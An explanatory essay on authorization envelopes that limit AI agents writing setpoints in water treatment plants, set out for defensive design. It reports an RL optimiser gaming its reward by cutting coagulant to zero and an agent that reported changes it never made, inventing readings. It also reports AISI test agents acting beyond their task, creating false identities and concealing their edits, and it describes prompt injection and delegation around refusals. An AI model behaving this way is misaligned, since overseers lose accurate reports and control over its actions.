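# Authorization envelopes for AI agents that control water treatment and other physical plant

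## How a waterworks is controlled and where an AI agent enters

An authorization envelope is a written, machine-enforced statement of what an AI agent may change in a physical plant, within what numerical limits, under what conditions, and when it must hand the decision to a person. An AI agent here is software that uses an AI model to read the state of the plant, decide what to do and issue commands through tools. A drinking-water works is a good place to study these envelopes because engineers understand its processes well and the effects of a wrong command can reach people's taps within hours.

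### From the intake to the tap

A conventional waterworks draws raw water from a river or lake and first removes the dirt. In the simplest layout in the US Environmental Protection Agency's disinfection manual (EPA, 2022), a coagulant makes fine particles clump together, the clumps settle in a basin, and filters remove most of what remains. Chlorine goes in after the filters. The water then spends time in a contact tank (a "clearwell" in American usage), where the chlorine inactivates microbes, and passes a monitoring point on its way to the distribution system. Pumps push it into the mains and up to a service reservoir, a covered tank that usually stands above the town. The reservoir fills when people use little water and empties when they use a lot, and its height helps keep the mains under pressure.

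Too little chlorine lets bacteria, viruses and parasites such as *Giardia* survive treatment, and the first sign may be people falling ill. Too much makes the water smell and taste bad and, at high concentrations, irritates the eyes and stomach. Chlorine also reacts with organic matter to form by-products, some of which are harmful if people drink them for years. EPA's *Disinfection Profiling and Benchmarking* (1999) presents the American disinfection rules as a trade-off between inactivating pathogens and limiting those by-products.

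Pressure and stored water can also be too low or too high. When pressure in a main drops, fire hydrants and taps on upper floors run weak, and dirty water from the surrounding ground can enter through leaks. High pressure, or a sudden change in pressure, can burst pipes. A reservoir that is too low leaves no reserve for a fire or a pump failure, and one that is too full overflows. Water that sits in a reservoir for days also loses its chlorine.

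### Dose, residual and CT

The dose is the amount of chlorine the plant adds to each litre of water. The residual is the chlorine still present after some has reacted with substances in the water. The plant sets the dose but only partly controls the residual. For example, after a storm washes organic matter into the river, the same dose leaves a smaller residual.

EFC Network (2025), a training body for small American utilities, teaches operators that disinfection depends mainly on the concentration of residual disinfectant and how long it stays in contact with the water. Acidity, temperature and cloudiness also matter. Engineers multiply concentration by contact time to get CT, measured in milligram-minutes per litre.

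The contact time in that product is shorter than the average time water spends in the tank, because some water takes a short cut from inlet to outlet. The calculation uses the time by which the fastest tenth of the water has passed through, which TCEQ, the Texas environmental regulator, writes as T10. If nobody has measured T10 with a tracer, engineers estimate it by multiplying the theoretical residence time by a baffling factor, which expresses how well the tank's internal walls prevent short cuts. EPA gives a factor of 0.1 for a tank with no baffles, 0.5 for one with average baffling and 1.0 for a long pipe.

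The example plant is invented, and all its figures are illustrative.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Flow | 10,000 m³ a day, or 417 m³ an hour |
| Chlorine dose | 2.0 mg/L, about 20 kg of chlorine a day |
| Residual at the contact tank outlet | 1.0 mg/L |
| Contact tank | 1,000 m³, baffling factor 0.5 |
| Mean residence time | 1,000 ÷ 417 = 2.4 hours, or 144 minutes |
| Effective contact time | 144 × 0.5 = 72 minutes |
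| CT | 1.0 × 72 = 72 mg·min/L |
| Service reservoir | 800 m² in area, 5 m deep, normal level 3.5 m |
| Water stored at the normal level | 800 × 3.5 = 2,800 m³, or 6.7 hours of mean flow |

A worked example in the EPA manual shows how much baffles matter. Its tank holds 282,000 gallons (about 1,070 m³), nearly the same as the example plant's, but receives less than a fifth of the flow. The theoretical residence time is 813 minutes, but because the tank has no baffles, the effective contact time is only 81 minutes. With a residual of 0.8 mg/L, this gives a CT of 65.

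The example plant's effective contact time of 72 minutes is an average. A real calculation would be stricter, because EPA uses the peak hourly flow and a low water level, which both shorten contact time. If the flow through the example plant's tank rose by half, to 625 m³ an hour, effective contact time would fall to 48 minutes and CT, at the same residual, to 48. An order to refill the reservoir quickly therefore weakens disinfection, even though it includes no instruction about chlorine.

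### Loops, controllers and screens

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and networks that monitor and move physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its 2023 guide to OT security. A sensor sends a measurement to a controller, which compares it with a setpoint (the target value) and sends a command to an actuator such as a valve or a motor. In a waterworks, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged industrial computer that repeats this cycle many times a minute without anyone watching.

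Chlorine dosing commonly uses two loops, one inside the other. The inner loop calculates the dosing pump's speed from the dose setpoint and the measured flow. At a setpoint of 2.0 mg/L and a flow of 417 m³ an hour, the example plant needs 833 grams of chlorine an hour. The outer loop compares the measured chlorine residual with its target and raises or lowers the dose setpoint. In many plants an operator does this by hand.

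Operators monitor and adjust the controllers through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that gathers measurements from the whole system and shows them on screens. SCADA polls the controllers at regular intervals, for which NIST gives 5 or 60 seconds as examples, and sends them new setpoints over the same links. Each measurement, setpoint or switch position has a named point, called a tag. *Improving Water Treatment Using Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, 2022) lists tags from a pilot plant in Alberta, such as FIT101 for the inlet flow and TUIT310 for the cloudiness of the filtered water.

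Tag names can be misleading. On the same pilot plant, the coagulant dosing rate depended on two tags, DOSMAX and AUTO SP. Liu found that the pump ran at 10 mL a minute multiplied by AUTO SP and divided by DOSMAX, up to a maximum of 10 mL a minute. Anyone who halved DOSMAX, thinking it capped the dose, would have doubled the dose, up to the pump's maximum.

Two further mechanisms deal with abnormal conditions. An alarm tells a person that a value has left its expected range, and the plant keeps running as before until that person acts. An interlock is fixed logic or wiring that blocks or stops equipment when a dangerous condition is met, regardless of any command. For example, it might stop the chlorine pump when no water is flowing. Refineries, chemical works and nuclear plants also have safety instrumented systems, with their own sensors and logic. NIST notes that these are often independent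 of the ordinary controls, so a control failure does not disable them. A waterworks may have only interlocks, and some of those may sit in the same PLC as the everyday control program, where anyone who can rewrite the PLC can remove them.

Engineers sort this equipment into layers using the Purdue model. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, used the model in joint guidance with seven partner agencies to show where AI already appears or might.

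| Level | Equipment in a waterworks | AI uses that the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Flow meters, chlorine analysers, pumps, valves | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs | Small pre-trained models, for instance to detect anomalies |
| 2 | SCADA and operator screens | Early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian (the archive of past measurements) | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
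| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and AI agents for workflow and analysis |

In this scheme, predictive models typically work on levels 0 to 3, and language models on levels 4 and 5, perhaps using data exported from the plant.

### Four positions for an agent

A read-only agent receives measurements but cannot send commands to the control system, so it cannot change the dose. It can still cause harm through the people who rely on it, for example if it summarises a large number of alarms and omits the one they needed to act on.

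An advising agent proposes a change, such as raising the dose setpoint from 2.0 to 2.2 mg/L, and an operator enters it or ignores it. The operator is the last check before the plant changes. That check weakens if the advice has been right for months and the operator has stopped comparing the advice with the instrument readings.

When an agent writes setpoints, they go to the controller without anyone entering them. The agent has taken over the outer loop, or the operator's part in it, while the PLC still runs the pump and the interlocks still work. Neither the PLC nor the interlocks guarantees a sensible setpoint. Suppose the agent in the example plant writes 0.2 mg/L when it meant 2.0. The water consumes 1.0 mg/L, so no residual remains, but the inner loop registers no fault because the PLC is holding the dose at exactly 0.2.

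An agent that changes control logic has the widest reach because it edits the program in the PLC. It can change how the controller calculates the dose, change the value at which an alarm sounds, and add or remove a programmed interlock. NIST advises plants to keep the physical key on a PLC in the "Run" position except during programming. On controllers whose key blocks remote changes, this prevents the agent from editing the program while the key is in that position.

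CISA and ASD's ACSC mainly distinguish passive AI systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's normal change-approval procedure, from active ones, which influence control directly. They caution that with active systems, a problem can grow before the operators know about it.

### Learned optimisers and language-model agents

Vendors use the word "agent" for two different kinds of software. One is a learned optimiser for a single control loop. Liu built one for the pilot plant in Alberta using reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and learns to choose those that earn more. It controlled the coagulant dose and could raise it, lower it or leave it alone. In the fuller specification of the task, each step changes the dose by 0.5 mL a minute, within a range of 0 to 10 mL a minute.

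An optimiser with such a narrow set of actions is easy to bound, but it can still optimise for the wrong thing. Liu's first reward function penalised cloudy water and heavy use of coagulant. In the winter of 2021 the river was so clean that the filtered water met the cloudiness limit without coagulant, and in all five runs the agent cut the dose to zero, which maximised its reward. Nobody drank the water, because the pilot plant sent it to the drain. After talking to operators, Liu listed as a defect that the reward ignored free chlorine. Coagulant also removes organic matter, which uses up chlorine later if it stays in the water. The pilot plant had no sensor for free chlorine in the treated water, so a later version of the reward included a measure of organic carbon as a stand-in.

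A language-model agent takes instructions in ordinary language and chooses which tools to use. If an operator tells it to keep the reservoir full over the weekend at the lowest electricity cost, it might query the historian, look up tariffs, write new pump setpoints, acknowledge an alarm and e-mail an engineer. No designer has listed its possible actions in advance the way Liu did, so it can take any action that its tools and account allow. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA and ASD's ACSC point out, so the same readings may lead to different commands on different days. The agencies also name prompt injection as a risk specific to AI. An attacker plants text in something the model reads, such as a maintenance note, and the model may follow it as an instruction.

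A single-loop optimiser can therefore have limits built into its design, but a language-model agent with broad tools needs limits from outside. The agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

### What vendors offer in 2026

Vendors do not yet describe any waterworks product that gives a language-model agent free access to the controls. Emerson, a large maker of control systems, has announced five agents for its Ovation platform, which power and water plants use. According to Automation World, they rank alarms, forecast equipment failures, look for root causes, guide operators through control sequences and find badly tuned loops. Emerson says the agents work autonomously in the background, but by its own account they produce recommendations, which in the case of loop tuning are for engineers to review. The company promised a phased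 launch in the autumn.

RLTune, from the start-up RLCore, is a learned optimiser that sits on top of a plant's existing controls and writes to the process. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* covered its launch at the 2026 conference of the American Water Works Association. RLTune first trains on a year or two of past data. The company says it then continues to learn as it adjusts chemical doses, pumps and blowers. RLCore's chief executive, Ganesh Rao, cited savings of 15% or 20% for one customer whose monthly power bill is about a quarter of a million. That figure came from the company's own simulation, before any results from the customer's plant.

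RLCore stresses that operators can take manual control at any moment, since they have information that the software lacks, such as that a football game will raise demand. Being able to take over is a weaker safeguard than approving each change beforehand. Martha White, the company's chief technology officer, told WaterWorld that people have no time to sit at a terminal and change a dosing rate every five minutes. That pace would mean 288 changes a day, and nobody will review them one by one. The instruments are also slow to show the effect of a change. If an agent changed the chlorine dose in the example plant every five minutes, it would make fourteen further changes before a tenth of the water dosed at the first change had reached the analyser at the tank outlet.

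## What an authorization envelope is

An authorization envelope has nine fields. Software outside the agent checks every command against them before the command reaches the controller.

Other work from 2026 uses the word "envelope" for related ideas. In *AI-GRACE*, Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) propose an "Agent Operating Envelope" that specifies an agent's permitted actions and the conditions for escalation, and is meant for organisations in general. *Right to History* (2026) formally defines an envelope as a temporary authorization with an issuer, a budget and a set of targets. In a waterworks, a command also carries a physical quantity, and whether that quantity is safe depends on what the plant is doing at the time.

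### The nine fields

| Field | What it contains | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A name and credential that belong to this agent alone | Commands that nobody can trace to the agent |
| Writable tags | The tags the agent may write, each by its exact name | Changes to equipment outside the agent's task |
| Allowed range | The lowest and highest value for each tag | Gross errors, such as 0.2 for 2.0 |
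| Allowed change | The largest step, the largest total change over a period, and the wait between changes | Sudden swings and slow drift |
| Conditions of validity | The plant states in which the permission holds | Commands that rest on a faulty sensor or an outdated assumption |
| Expiry | The date and time at which the permission ends | Permissions that outlive their reason |
| Escalation rule | The decisions that belong to a named person, with a deadline and a default if no answer comes | Decisions beyond the agent's competence |
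| Fallback | How the plant runs without the agent | A plant with nobody in charge after the agent stops |
| Grantor | The person who approved the envelope | Permissions that nobody answers for |

An agent that shares an operator's login does not satisfy the envelope's first field. The log will record the agent's dose changes as the operator's, and nobody can block the agent without also locking out the operator. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI identity separate from the usual machine and user identifiers.

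An authorization envelope needs separate fields for a setpoint's allowed range and for how much an agent may change it. For example, in an experiment at the Korea Institute of Energy Research, Joo and Kim (2026, *Narrow and Deep*) let language-model agents change setpoints on a working plant that supplies dry air to a test chamber. Before each command took effect, fixed code checked the tag, the range, whether a person had recently written to the plant, the step size, the hourly and cumulative change, and the waiting time. In one task, the agent could set the supply air anywhere from 15 to 21 °C. That range would have let it warm the chamber by about 1 °C, but the 3 °C limit on cumulative change allowed only about half that warming.

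The check for recent human commands is a condition of validity that stops an agent from undoing what an operator has just done. Other conditions concern the assumptions behind the envelope's limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes tying an agent's authority to the evidence that justified it, so that the authority changes when the evidence no longer applies. Suppose engineers at the example plant let the agent set the chlorine dose between 1.8 and 2.4 mg/L because the water normally consumes 1.0 mg/L. If the water consumes 1.8 mg/L after a storm, the lowest permitted dose leaves no residual chlorine. The envelope should therefore lapse when chlorine consumption leaves the range the engineers assumed.

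### The decision rule

A command names an agent, a tag and a new value. The software allows it only if all of these statements are true:

- The sender is the agent named in the envelope.
- The tag is on the list.
- The value lies between the minimum and the maximum for that tag.
- The step, the total recent change and the time since the last change are within their limits.
- Every condition of validity holds.
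- The envelope has not expired, and its grantor was entitled to approve it and has not withdrawn it.
- The escalation rule does not reserve the command for a person, or that person has approved it.
- The plant is not running in fallback.

An envelope might limit the dose to between 1.8 and 2.4 mg/L and each change to at most 0.1 mg/L. If the current dose is 2.0 mg/L, the agent may set it to 2.1 but not to 2.3, which is within the range but requires too large a step. A command of 0.2 mg/L would violate both limits.

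If the agent sends 0.2 when it meant 2.0, the software should refuse the value and not round it up to 1.8, the nearest permitted value. Rounding would set the wrong dose and hide the mistake. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework for agents that run chemical processes, rejects out-of-range setpoints, unknown targets and malformed requests, and returns them to the agent for correction. Some commands need a third outcome between acceptance and refusal. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying business agents, authorizes a proposed action, denies it or holds it until a person approves it.

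The system refuses any request the envelope does not mention. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why this default is safer in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). When designers list what a program may not do and forget an item, the system allows something dangerous and perhaps nobody notices, whereas an omission from a list of permitted actions blocks a legitimate request and somebody soon complains. At the pilot plant in Alberta, for example, a rule that forbade the agent to write AUTO SP but omitted DOSMAX would have let the agent change the coagulant dose.

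Default refusal also blocks useful actions. In Joo and Kim's 14 live runs, the safety layer refused 25 of 61 commands. It refused 15 of those because they named a setpoint that the run did not allow. Eleven of the 15 concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. The agents still brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 runs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that designers should judge such mechanisms by their false refusals and the burden on users, as well as by the attacks they prevent.

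Saltzer and Schroeder call refusal "a safe situation", which is usually true for a computer file. But refusing a command in a waterworks leaves the old setpoint in force, which may have become dangerous. After the storm, a dose of 2.0 mg/L leaves a residual of only 0.2 mg/L, and CT falls from 72 to about 14. If the agent requests 2.8 mg/L and the software refuses, the water remains poorly disinfected. An envelope for physical plant therefore needs an escalation rule and a fallback, which an ordinary access rule can omit.

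### Least privilege and capabilities

The list of writable tags applies the old computer security principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as giving every program and user only the privileges needed to complete the job. Organisations have mostly assigned permissions by role instead, which *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) attributes to the impossibility of issuing a person with new permissions for every task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so the software can set permissions for each task. For example, an agent that must keep the reservoir full over the weekend needs write access to the pump setpoints until Monday morning, but not to the chlorine dose.

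*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that when software estimates the authority a task needs, the estimate can be too narrow or too broad, and a manipulated instruction might produce one that suits an attacker. At a waterworks, software can reasonably choose among envelopes that an engineer has approved, but it should not write new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise calls for explicit authorization whenever an agent's access grows, so that the agent does not inherit the added access from broader permissions assigned at deployment.

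Computer scientists have two standard ways to record permissions. An access control list is attached to the protected object and names everyone who may use it. The user holds a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may use a particular object. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) adapts capabilities to AI agents. Its signed token records the agent's identity, the authority that granted access, the target resource and the limits on use, which correspond to four or five fields of an authorization envelope.

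A token of this kind makes an envelope hard to forge but does not help anyone choose its contents, so people who understand chlorine still have to set the chlorine range. *CAPMAS* (2026), which builds on similar tokens, acknowledges that they cannot determine which privileges a task needs.

### Five things that are not envelopes

**Safe operating limits** describe what equipment can withstand, whoever controls it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines safe upper and lower limits as equipment design limits and distinguishes them from operating limits set for quality. A chlorine pump might deliver 5 mg/L all day without damage, but an engineer would not let the agent choose that dose.

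**Alarm limits** do not block actions, and they are a poor source for an envelope's limits. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common* describes plants that cite their alarm and interlock settings as their operating limits, although many alarms are set for product quality or convenience.

An interlock covers one dangerous condition. For example, an interlock that stops the chlorine pump at zero flow does not prevent a dose of 0.2 mg/L at normal flow. An authorization envelope applies to one agent's commands and stops a bad command before it takes effect. The interlock still works if the envelope contains a mistake.

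**Login permissions** control which functions an account may use. An operator with write access to the dose setpoint can enter 0.2 or 2.0, in any weather, for as long as the account exists. The plant relies on the operator's training to determine which values are appropriate and when.

**An instruction in the agent's prompt** is a request that the model might not follow. In *Neuro-Agentic Control* (2026), a language model proposes how to drain tanks in a water treatment plant, using a prompt that lists alarm thresholds, permitted actuators and prohibited actions. The framework also restricts the output format and simulates each strategy, so it does not depend on the prompt alone. A prompt without such checks would fail whenever the model misread it or obeyed a contrary instruction hidden in a maintenance note. Cuneo and colleagues advise enforcing important prohibitions in ways that do not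 depend on how the agent interprets them, wherever feasible.

Telling the agent its limits still makes sense, because an agent that knows them will probably send fewer commands that get refused. Joo and Kim deliberately withheld the limits, so their agents had to discover them through refusals.

### How the numeric limits nest

Process engineers already work with nested limits. Chemical Processing describes a normal operating zone, then a response zone in which operators or automatic controls correct a deviation, and then the safe limit. Some equipment has a further buffer between the safe limit and the worst consequences. The agent's range fits inside the normal operating zone, and the interlock acts just before the safe limit.

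The following illustrative figures apply this to high water in the example plant's 800 m² reservoir. The times assume the worst case, in which the works pumps in 417 m³ an hour and nobody draws any water.

| Limit | Water level | Volume before the next limit | Time before the next limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level setpoint the agent may write | 4.0 m | 160 m³ | 23 minutes |
| Operating limit | 4.2 m | 240 m³ | 35 minutes |
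| High-level alarm | 4.5 m | 240 m³ | 35 minutes |
| Interlock stops the filling pumps | 4.8 m | 160 m³ | 23 minutes |
| Overflow | 5.0 m | – | – |

The gap above 4.0 m allows for overshoot, since the level may keep rising after it reaches the setpoint. The gap between the operating limit and the alarm lets the controls or an operator correct a small excursion before the alarm sounds. If the two were equal, the alarm would sound so often that operators might start to ignore it. The gap between the alarm and the interlock gives a person time to act. The last gap allows for the time the pumps take to stop and for error in the level sensor, and a sensor that reads 10 cm low would use up half of it.

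*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows the effect of leaving no gap between a required operating value and a safety limit. A language model chose targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes, and a rule-based gate blocked any proposal that would break one of nine safety constraints. In one set of 250 test cases, the gate intervened 590 times. In 534 of them, the required product purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so the gate obstructed even well-behaved operation. The evidence comes from one simulated column and mainly one model, but the placement of the limits caused the problem, so it could affect any agent.

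Integrity operating windows are limits on process variables beyond which equipment will degrade if the deviation lasts long enough, as Davis explains in *Implementing an 'Integrity Operating Window' Program*. The American Petroleum Institute sorts these limits by urgency: a critical limit requires the operator to act immediately, a standard limit allows a set period for correction, and an informational limit usually requires no operational response. Inspectioneering's *Integration of Integrity Operating Windows into Process Safety Management* (2020) gives typical times to damage of hours to days for critical limits and weeks to months for standard ones. An authorization envelope can likewise allow some values only for a limited time.

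### Hard cases

An agent can choose a permitted value for a purpose the grantor did not intend. For example, it might hold the dose at 1.8 mg/L for weeks to save money on chlorine, which lowers the residual to 0.8 mg/L and CT to 58. The envelope does not stop this because the decision rule checks only whether the value is permitted. A field for the agent's stated purpose would add little, since software could record the reason but not verify it. The grantor should instead approve only values that are acceptable whatever the reason for choosing them. If 1.8 mg/L is acceptable for a day but not for a month, the envelope needs another field that limits how long the agent may hold that dose.

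An agent that cannot write a dose below 1.8 mg/L may still be able to cause a forbidden result through another tag, by raising the flow. Raising it to 625 m³ an hour would cut CT to 48 and weaken disinfection more than the minimum dose does at normal flow. Default refusal prevents this if the pump setpoint is not on the agent's list. If both tags are on the list, every field may permit the command, so the envelope also needs a limit on the result, such as a minimum calculated CT. Rosenthal's gate checks results by copying the state of the plant and simulating the next 30 minutes under the proposed setpoints. The gate's model and the plant were the same simulation, an advantage that no real waterworks has.

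An agent told to clear a high-level alarm could raise the alarm threshold from 4.5 to 4.9 m instead of lowering the water. An envelope as defined here prevents this as long as the threshold is not a tag the agent can write to. *OperAItor* explicitly bars its agent from changing protection thresholds, retuning controllers or bypassing the safety system. Broad grants such as "all reservoir tags" are dangerous because they may include the alarm settings along with the pump setpoints. To find out whether someone can reach a file, Saltzer and Schroeder ask who can change the file's permissions, then who can change that rule, and so on. By the same reasoning, the agent must have no way to edit its own envelope or alter the software that enforces it.

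After a refusal, the agent might ask a second agent with wider permissions to make the change. The nine fields do not prevent this, because the second agent is a permitted sender. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it misuses its authority on another's behalf. The envelope also needs a field for a delegation rule, which requires a command made at another agent's request to satisfy both agents' envelopes. *Right to History* similarly requires delegated authority to be a subset of the authority the delegating agent still has. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* also forbids an agent from getting around a refusal through another tool or agent.

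A request to a person is harder to control, because the operator has the authority to make the change. An agent that writes "please set the dose to 3.0" in a chat window may persuade a tired operator who does not know that the software has just refused that value. The escalation rule should send such requests through one channel, with the refused command and the reason for refusal attached. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presents a stricter design, in which agents cannot start the approval process for high-risk operations. In a waterworks, the enforcing software could start that process when a command triggers the escalation rule, so that the agent would not choose who receives the request or how it is worded.

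*The agent does nothing while the plant drifts.* Suppose the water's chlorine consumption rises overnight from 1.0 to 1.5 mg/L and the agent leaves the dose at 2.0. The residual and CT both fall by half, but there is no command for the decision rule to check. Joo and Kim observed a version of this failure. In one temperature run, the agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes, yet it reported five setpoint changes and invented readings to confirm four of them. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed the problem to the plant.

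The fallback field needs a trigger based on measurements rather than the agent's reports to catch an agent's failure to act. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to define thresholds at which a plant reverts to non-AI control. The example plant might switch to its fallback if the residual stayed below 0.7 mg/L for 15 minutes, whether or not the agent had sent any commands.

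## Why an inherited permission to manage the system is dangerous

An inherited permission is access that an agent has because it runs under an account or role made for a person or another program. It takes minutes to set up. Someone at the works gives the agent an operator's login and an instruction to manage the system, and the agent can start the same afternoon. The argument against doing this has four premises:

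- An account gives access to more of the plant than any one task needs.
- Training, licensing, habit and limited effort restrain a human operator, and an account carries none of them over to an agent.
- An agent with a broad goal may try any control it can reach.
- A controller carries out a valid command whoever sends it.

If these assumptions hold, the agent's access determines the worst it can do, whatever anyone intended. The worst case is the most harmful command or sequence of commands that its account can issue in the plant's present state. A better model or a clearer prompt makes harmful commands less likely but doesn't reduce the harm they could do. To limit that harm, the utility has to remove commands from the account's permissions or add interlocks that make the remaining commands less harmful.

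The Australian Signals Directorate and five American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies reached the same conclusion in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026: "Privileges assigned to agents directly determine the level of risk they can introduce." The agencies wrote for IT environments and illustrated the point with invented scenarios, so this is expert judgement, not a record of incidents in physical plant.

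### An account is wider than the task

Utilities give operators broad accounts because one person on a night shift may have to deal with anything. Suppose an agent at the example plant inherits such an account and must keep the reservoir full over a weekend at the lowest electricity cost.

| What the account can do | Needed for the task? | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| Set the reservoir level | Yes | At a setpoint of 5.0 m, only the interlock at 4.8 m prevents an overflow |
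| Start and stop the filling pumps | Yes | With the pumps off, mean demand empties the reservoir from its normal level in 6.7 hours |
| Set the chlorine dose from 0 to 5 mg/L | No | At 0 there is no disinfection; at 5 the residual is 4.0 mg/L, four times normal |
| Change the high-level alarm | No | At 4.9 m, the interlock stops the pumps before any alarm sounds |
| Acknowledge alarms | No | An operator overlooks a fault that the agent has marked as seen |

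Accounts also accumulate access over time. For example, an operator covering for a colleague in the laboratory might be given access to the chlorine analyser's settings and still have it three years later. Security engineers call this privilege creep. It persists because surplus access, unlike missing access, doesn't stop anyone's work. An agent that takes over the account gets all of its access, including any the owner has forgotten.

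The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list "unintended role inheritance", misconfiguration and overly broad entitlements among the causes of excessive access. In their main scenario, an organisation uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, e-mail and contracts, and reviews these permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trust whatever it does.

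An agent at a waterworks could take on new tasks in a similar way. It starts with the reservoir. A few months later somebody asks it to monitor chlorine use, and then to adjust the dose when the river is dirty. If the agent had its own short list of writable tags, an engineer would have to add the dose setpoint and choose limits for it. With an inherited account, the agent already has access, so nobody has to approve the new task.

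Narrow permissions prevent some useful changes, and some people argue that they make agents useless. Suppose electricity is cheaper at night and the example plant could save money by treating 500 m³ an hour then. The higher flow would cut effective contact time from 72 to 60 minutes, but a dose of 2.2 mg/L would raise the residual to 1.2 mg/L and bring CT back to 72 mg·min/L. An agent that can write both setpoints could find this combination and use it the same night, which an agent limited to the pump setpoints could not do.

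The agent could still propose the idea, because finding the combination requires reading the flow, the tariff and the residual, and a utility can give an agent much broader read access than write access. An engineer could then approve an envelope that covers both setpoints and sets a minimum CT. The utility loses some nights of savings while the engineer checks the idea. A narrow permission does not have to stop the agent from doing its job, since most of Joo and Kim's live-plant runs reached their target despite frequent refusals.

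### What an operator has that an account lacks

Human operators already hold this broad access, and most waterworks run safely. It is reasonable to ask why an agent should get less.

An inherited permission is dangerous partly because the utility relied on more than the account when it gave a person that access. It hired someone with training and, in many places, a licence that they could lose. An operator who has typed 2.0 into the dose field for ten years will probably notice that 0.2 looks wrong. They may also smell the chlorine or hear that a pump has stopped. The agent inherits only the account, which consists of a name, a password and a list of functions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say more generally that governance designed for people does not always work for autonomous agents.

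People change settings less often than an agent can, partly because each change takes effort. Suppose, for illustration, that an operator changes the chlorine dose four times a day and an agent changes it every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If each makes one gross error, such as a misplaced decimal point, in every 10,000 changes, the operator would make one about every seven years and the agent about every five weeks. To be as safe as the operator with the same access, the agent would need an error rate per change 72 times lower. A good agent might achieve that, but the utility would have to observe a great many commands to confirm it.

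People also leave much of their access unused because exploring it takes too much effort. No operator spends a night shift trying several hundred tags to see which of them lowers the electricity bill. An agent can do that quickly, so access that was harmless for years because nobody used it may no longer be harmless.

The objection does expose a weakness in how plants handle human operators. A dose field that accepts 0.2 from an agent also accepts it from a tired operator, and a limit in the controller would protect the plant from both.

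### An agent may use whatever it can reach

Liu's optimiser could control only the coagulant dose, which it cut to zero. The best evidence of what agents do with wider access comes from computer security tests.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran seven models as agents on simulated computer networks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet.

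The worst incident involved an agent that tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

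AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and some of them used it to contact strangers. None of them broke out of its test environment. An operator's account creates the same risk at a waterworks. The utility provides the account so that the agent can fill the reservoir, but it also lets the agent change the chlorine dose.

The conditions were unusual because the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous behaviour, and had not told the agents to avoid real targets. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules. The faulty prompt is only part of the explanation, because agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge as intended. The institute cannot yet say when the agents understood that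 they were acting in the real world.

The overall figure of 10 in 122 runs combines models that behaved very differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of the 43 runs in which the institute used it, or about one in five. The other two actions came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the one-in-five rate is unreliable because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. Nobody can convert these numbers into a probability that an agent scheduling pumps will interfere with chlorine dosing.

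A well-tested agent may be unlikely to misbehave, and a utility can reasonably give likely outcomes more weight than worst cases if it can estimate that likelihood and keep the estimate current. AISI, whose job is to make such estimates, had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. It says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models became more capable. A waterworks that accepts a vendor's new model without reviewing the agent's account would make the same mistake, with far less expertise than AISI.

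In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA) published voluntary practices for what they call "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaches the limits set by its task or by human oversight, without direction from an operator or an attacker. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, points out that an account may have permission to use a tool even though the task does not authorize every use of it.

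### A controller carries out any valid command

A PLC may check that a command has the right format and comes from a session with the right password. It has no information about why somebody sent the command.

On 5 February 2021, the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, jumped from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Treatment plants add a little of this caustic chemical to make water less acidic. CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* attributed the change to unidentified intruders who used the plant's SCADA software. Staff noticed and corrected it before the software raised an alarm.

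The high setting lasted a few minutes, and Good Morning America reported that the water would have taken 24 to 36 hours to reach the distribution system. City manager Al Braithwaite said at the time that acidity alarms would have alerted staff even if nobody had seen the change, according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021). The incident did not test that claim, because someone saw the change first. The example plant would leave less time, because a tenth of the water passes through its contact tank within 72 minutes.

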